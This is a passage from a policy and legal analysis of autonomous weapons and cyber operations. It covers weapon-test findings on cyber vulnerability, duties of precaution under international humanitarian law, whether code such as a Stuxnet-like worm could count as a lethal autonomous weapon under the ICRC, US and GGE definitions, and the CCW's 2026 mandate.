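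Operating without a communications link also reduces human control, because the link that an enemy could jam or hijack is the one operators would use to recall the weapon, update its software or order it to shut down. Designers could make the weapon shut itself down whenever it loses contact, but then an enemy could disable it by jamming the link. If they let it keep operating, it would do so even if it had been compromised. An autonomous weapon may still rely on satellite navigation and on sensors that an enemy can deceive, and attackers can reach its software before launch, during maintenance or through a supplier.

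The argument for resilience is therefore strongest for short missions against well-defined military targets, because circumstances have little time to change and a recall is less likely to be needed. It is much weaker for a weapon that searches a wide area for hours or days.

### What weapons tests have found

Vignard's main evidence about real weapons comes from the Pentagon's operational testing office. Its director, Michael Gilmore, concluded after a 2014 review of US weapons that nearly all the systems tested were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack. Testers were still finding new flaws.

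DOT&E's latest results, in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), suggest that the problem persists. In the 2025 fiscal year, testers rated 12 systems on survivability, the ability to withstand enemy action. They rated six as survivable, two as partly survivable and four as not survivable, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, they had rated only 40 of 132 systems (30%) as survivable.

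The rise from 30% to 50% may be due to chance, because the latest figure covers only 12 systems and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 79%. Survivability also covers physical attack and electronic warfare, so neither percentage measures cybersecurity alone or is directly comparable with Gilmore's finding.

The tests may also miss serious flaws. DOT&E considered testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations, and the limitations it lists include networks and subsystems that were off limits to cyber testers. Attackers working for a foreign state are the most likely to target an advanced weapon. DOT&E's earlier *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers 49 assessments in the 2022 fiscal year, says that shortages of staff and resources limited the office's ability to imitate them.

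Staffing has since become a bigger concern. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported that cuts since May 2025 "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" the testing office can provide, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The cuts coincide with a push to field weapons faster. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of programmes on a streamlined acquisition path. If testers examine fewer weapons, and less thoroughly, they will report fewer flaws even if security does not improve.

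These results mostly concern ordinary weapons, so they support Vignard's argument about shared weaknesses much more than the claims about autonomy. One relevant case is LRASM 1.1, an American anti-ship missile that flies to a set point by satellite navigation and then locates its target with its own sensors. The US Navy ran a cyber test in May 2025 and planned another, simulating an adversary, for late that year. The missile had so far been test-fired only in benign conditions, and DOT&E did not yet have enough data to judge its survivability, although the Navy was already fielding it. A planned upgrade adds longer-range communications, which could give operators more control but also give attackers another link to target.

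Testing AI itself is at an earlier stage. In January 2025, Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that the Pentagon's testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies, including AI and cyber warfare. In the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E completed work for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. In May 2025, Pentagon official David McKeown told Breaking Defense (2025) that service members did not yet fully understand where their weapons were vulnerable. His department was developing "scorecards" to help them.

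### Legal duties to secure weapons

A hijacked weapon that kills civilians raises a legal question as well as a technical one. *Cybersecurity of weapon systems* (Kajander, Liivoja and Naagel, 2025) covers both international law's requirements for the security of weapons and technical standards. The article came out of a project at the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE). Both subjects are needed because a legal duty to take care does not specify which protections engineers should build, and a state that neglects those protections is not legally responsible just because a technical standard includes them.

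One possible basis for a duty is the rule on precautions. Under IHL, armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Principle of precautions* explains that this rule covers any activity armed forces carry out with a view to combat, and also applies during planning. It is difficult to argue that commanders take constant care if they use a weapon they know an enemy can easily take over and turn on civilians.

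The duty requires reasonable conduct rather than perfect results, so a successful hack would not by itself prove that a state had broken the law. Because the duty protects civilians, a weapon whose only weakness is that an enemy can switch it off may raise no issue under this rule. The duty also applies only to parties to a conflict, but designers make many of the important security decisions years before any war.

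An Article 36 review can fill part of that last gap, because it takes place before a weapon is used and could reasonably cover foreseeable hacking. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* says states do not have to foresee every possible misuse of a weapon but owe greater diligence when a system learns. Reviewers could therefore ask for evidence of cyber testing.

Even a clear duty would be hard to enforce if investigators could not establish what happened. *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* assumes that when a conventional weapon goes wrong, the likely cause is an error by the user, an earlier error by a developer or buyer, or physical damage. A cyber operation adds the possibility that an enemy caused the failure and hid the evidence. Vignard expects that armed forces might have to ground a whole class of weapons while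 they looked for the cause. A state could also blame a hacker for its own mistake, so investigators would need records that an attacker could not alter, covering the weapon's software, sensor data and commands.

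## Whether cyber tools belong in the talks on lethal autonomous weapons

An attacker can use code against an autonomous weapon, but some code might also count as an autonomous weapon, which would bring it into the CCW talks. Vignard leaves governments to decide whether any code counts, and points out that the answer depends on how they define the weapons.

### The argument for inclusion

The argument for including some cyber tools is that code can be a weapon, can select and attack targets without human intervention, and can have lethal effects.

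Many lawyers accept that code can be a weapon. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats software as a weapon if it is used or designed to injure or kill people or to damage objects. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers covers a weapon that projects only light, which weakens the objection that code doesn't belong in a treaty on conventional weapons, which people tend to picture as things that fire or explode. Another objection is that code causes harm through the victim's own machinery, which makes it more like sabotage. But a torpedo is a weapon even though it sinks a ship largely by letting in the sea. This objection is stronger for general-purpose software, such as a program that finds flaws for whoever runs it.

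On the second premise, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Machines*, calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an AWS. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can search for a particular kind of target and strike while out of contact with its makers. Excluding the worm because its programmers described the target beforehand would also exclude many physical weapons, such as a missile that compares radar signals with a fixed list. The premise does not hold for the many cyber operations in which people direct each step.

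Vignard expects some people to object that cyberattacks are not "lethal", and answers with the example of Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Researchers discovered it in 2010. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the worm had to operate without live instructions. It spread between Windows computers, partly on infected USB drives, and looked for industrial controllers set up in a particular way. When it found them, it changed the speed of the centrifuges until many broke, while operators saw normal readings.

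Stuxnet showed that code can destroy physical equipment, though as far as anyone knows it killed no one. Vignard infers only that such effects could possibly kill people directly. This is reasonable, because controllers like those Stuxnet targeted also run chemical plants and power stations. There is also some evidence that cyberattacks cause deaths indirectly. King's College Hospital in London said in 2025 that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death.

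### Three definitions

The ICRC's 2015 definition covers "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning "a weapon system that can select and attack targets without human intervention". Vignard notes that this would not automatically exclude autonomous cyber operations. Before the definition could cover them, someone would have to decide whether the code is a weapon system.

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, has a definition similar to the ICRC's but excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". Vignard cites unnamed people familiar with the drafting, who said officials left cyber out for practical reasons, because its special problems would have delayed a policy the department urgently needed for robotic systems.

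The department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023 (Sari 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*). The text annotated by Scharre (2023) covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force as well as force that kills or destroys, though it still exempts cyberspace capabilities. This supports Vignard's account, because the drafters would hardly have needed an exception if the definition could never apply to code. But more than ten years after the first version, urgency no longer explains the exclusion very well.

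The GGE agreed its own definition, which it calls a characterization, in paragraph 25 of the report it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the main sentence, which describes a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without a human operator intervening, and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life".

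The word "weapons" is the first obstacle for cyber tools. The combination must include at least one weapon, so software alone qualifies only if it is itself a weapon. However, the sentence does not require a physical object.

Before the adoption, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, put his understanding of the other terms on record. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that "capable of" governs everything that follows it, so a system's purpose and primary function do not matter. The group had declined to adopt wording based on them. The "loss of life" requirement concerns what a system can do, and under sub-paragraph (b) a system stays within the characterization even if a particular use only injures people or damages objects.

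Under sub-paragraph (a), a system still qualifies if people give it only a category of targets, or the targets' characteristics, and it determines which objects to strike. It does not qualify if the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the timing, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). In den Bosch added that a "specific group of targets" means one that those people have determined, such as a particular military formation.

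Sub-paragraph (c) leaves room for future understandings. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), also mentioned the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". A government could therefore propose excluding cyber tools without renegotiating the main sentence.

Sari's main criticism concerns the words "operating together". Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a component counted as part of the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station may help a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch maintained that the new words meant the same thing and were chosen because delegations understood the old term differently. Sari doubts this. In a network of sensors, software and weapons, the parts may change from one strike to the next, so nobody can say in advance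 which of them form the weapon system. The paragraph, read literally, could include anything that could contribute to an attack, and each such component might then need an Article 36 review. This matters for cyber tools because they often supply information to a weapon without attacking anything themselves.

### Four cases

The three definitions give different answers in four hypothetical cases. In each one, software acts without a person approving its individual steps.

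| Case | ICRC, 2015 | US directive | GGE, paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worm like Stuxnet destroys machinery | Yes, if code can be a weapon | No | Only if the worm is a weapon and could also kill |
| An agent cuts a hospital's power | Yes, if code can be a weapon | No | Probably, if code can be a weapon and indirect deaths count |
| Code takes over an armed drone | Yes, if the drone then selects its own targets | No for the code, but yes for an autonomous drone | Yes, if the drone then selects its own targets |
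| An agent steals data | No | No | No, unless it works together with a weapon |

Sub-paragraph (b) covers a system that only destroys objects if it could also kill. A worm built solely to break one type of centrifuge may not meet this lethality requirement, but a version built for the controllers of a chemical plant might. Whether the definition covers a worm would then depend on its exact payload, which outsiders may understand only after months of analysis.

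If the worm's makers chose one plant and the worm waited there for suitable conditions, people selected the target but not the moment of attack. Sub-paragraph (a) excludes systems when people decide both, so this worm could still fall within the characterization.

In the hospital case, patients may die because ventilators stop. Under In den Bosch's understanding, purpose is irrelevant, so the agent's makers could not argue in defence that they wanted only to cause a blackout. But paragraph 25 refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", and it is unclear whether that includes deaths caused by a loss of power. Including them might cover almost any tool that can shut down an electricity grid, while excluding them might leave an operation that kills dozens of patients outside the characterization. IHL specially protects hospitals either way, so this choice would mainly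 affect what controls a state must apply before using the agent.

The drone is the easiest case for inclusion because it is clearly a weapon. If the attacker steers it by hand, a person is operating the system and paragraph 25 does not apply. If the code makes a remotely piloted drone select its own targets, the drone and the code together form a LAWS, even though neither was one before. If the drone could already select its own targets, it was a LAWS before the attack, and the attack changed only who controls it.

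The fourth agent seems to fall outside all three definitions because stealing data is normally espionage rather than an attack, though Sari's criticism makes this less certain under paragraph 25. If the agent finds the locations of enemy vehicles and sends them straight to a missile battery that chooses which vehicles to strike, the agent and the battery arguably operate together as one system. Under the older term "functionally integrated", the agent would count only if the battery needed its data.

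The ICRC's definition and paragraph 25 both depend on whether code is a weapon, which the CCW's parties have not decided. The US exception is much easier to apply, but it excludes even an agent designed to kill.

### What CCW states have said about cyber

Governments in the CCW talks have mostly treated cyber operations as a danger to autonomous weapons, a concern they noted in 2016. For the GGE's first meeting in 2017, its chair asked whether autonomous machines could be made "foolproof against hacking". Vignard reports that industry experts clearly answered no, although the only one quoted is a data scientist at the security company Endgame. The chair also asked whether to think of autonomous systems as physical robots or virtual machines, which bears more directly on whether the talks should cover cyber tools.

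In 2019 the treaty's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. One advises states to consider safeguards when they develop or acquire such weapons, including cyber security against hacking and data spoofing (feeding a system false data). The principle sets no minimum standard and creates no legal duty. Directive 3000.09 is somewhat stricter for US weapons, since it requires designs that minimise failures that could let unauthorised people gain control.

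The December 2025 draft had no measure on hacking or spoofing. The nearest one required that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". This would limit changes made by the weapon itself but not those made by a hacker, because a hacker is human. Other measures, on testing and on switching weapons off, would help against some intrusions but did not require protection from them.

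The September report probably has no such measure either. In den Bosch presented it to the review conference's preparatory committee a week after its adoption, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. His summary covered human control, risk reduction and accountability but not cyber security, and the detailed account in 日本時事新聞 lists no measure on it. The ICRC had not asked for a cyber security measure. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft characterization "workable and principled", and its main additions were a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and tighter limits on other targets. States have done little to build on the 2019 principle, which still stands.

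Delegates also seem to have argued very little about whether cyber tools qualify as LAWS. When Germany, Panama, Nigeria, Ireland, Colombia, Bangladesh, South Korea and New Zealand discussed paragraph 25 on the afternoon of 31 August, none of them raised cyber tools, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). They disagreed about lethality, integrated components and weapons whose targets people had chosen. Nigeria praised the paragraph as "technologically neutral", which could support including code, but it did not draw that conclusion. Panama pointed out that "lethal" has no legal basis in IHL, which protects people from injury as well as death. Removing lethality from the characterization would make it easier to include destructive cyber tools.

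### Separate talks and shared principles

Vignard advises states to keep the CCW and cyber talks separate, because cyber operations cast doubt on basic concepts of the UN Charter such as "territory" and "armed attack". A drone that crosses a border has plainly entered another state's territory, but it is less clear whether a cyber operation has done so when it passes through servers in five countries without anyone there noticing. States also disagree about when harm to a network amounts to an armed attack, which would permit force in self-defence.

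This is a good reason to keep a separate cyber forum, but a weaker reason to leave every cyber tool out of a CCW agreement. The disputes Vignard describes are mainly about when a state may use force at all, while the CCW talks are about how armed forces may use weapons in a conflict. Membership and procedure are also practical reasons to keep the forums separate. The CCW has 128 parties, while the cyber talks are open to every UN member. Both forums work by consensus, so a government in a merged forum could block progress on one subject to get its way on the other.

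Vignard expects agreements on human control over weapons to affect cyber operations too, perhaps even legally. The strength of that effect depends on where the duty of human control comes from. If IHL already requires human judgement over attacks, that requirement also covers attacks made with code. If human control is a special rule for LAWS, it covers only systems that meet the definition of LAWS, and a government could then argue that states had chosen not to restrict autonomous cyber operations.

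In den Bosch described control and human judgement as ways to ensure compliance with international law in armed conflict, which favours the broader reading. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that its references to control create no standards beyond existing IHL. Russia wants each state to decide what form control should take. The December draft stated that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair removed the reference to technology from paragraph 27 during the last week because some rules apply only to particular weapons. Without those words, the report gives slightly less support to anyone who wants to extend its principles to cyber operations.

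Later legal work has largely kept to the separation Vignard recommended, and examines autonomous cyber operations under existing law. In the NATO cyber centre's 2021 volume, for example, Tattersall and Copeland apply Article 36 reviews to autonomous cyber tools. These reviews need no agreed definition of LAWS, because the article covers any new means or method of warfare. In *Legal and ethical implications of autonomous cyber capabilities* (2023), Marta Stroppa calls for people to retain control in cyberspace, much as campaigners have done for physical weapons.

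States could adapt some of the rules proposed for autonomous weapons to cyber tools. The December draft suggested limiting a weapon's targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. For a cyber agent, the equivalents might be a list of permitted networks, an expiry date and a cap on the number of machines it may enter. Such limits would also suit automated network defences.

The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. A power station or telephone network usually becomes a military objective only through its use, if at all. Applied to cyber operations, the ICRC's rule would therefore prohibit autonomous attacks on many of the targets attackers would most want to reach.

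### The November 2026 mandate

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and had to decide what the GGE should do next. The United States wanted a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a majority backed a compromise deadline of 2028, but Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final hours. It also objected to a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions".

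On 21 November, the parties agreed that the group should instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They also endorsed the September report's elements, including paragraph 25. The group must consider how existing IHL applies to LAWS and whether states need to develop that law further. It must then recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol. Its report is due in 2028.

The mandate does not settle whether cyber tools can be LAWS. A state could propose an explicit exclusion, or wording that includes destructive code, but any other party could block either. Løvold thinks that governments serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. A treaty made elsewhere would not have to be limited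 to conventional weapons, so its drafters would have more freedom to include code. Within the CCW, states can next raise the question at the GGE's session from 1 to 5 March 2027.
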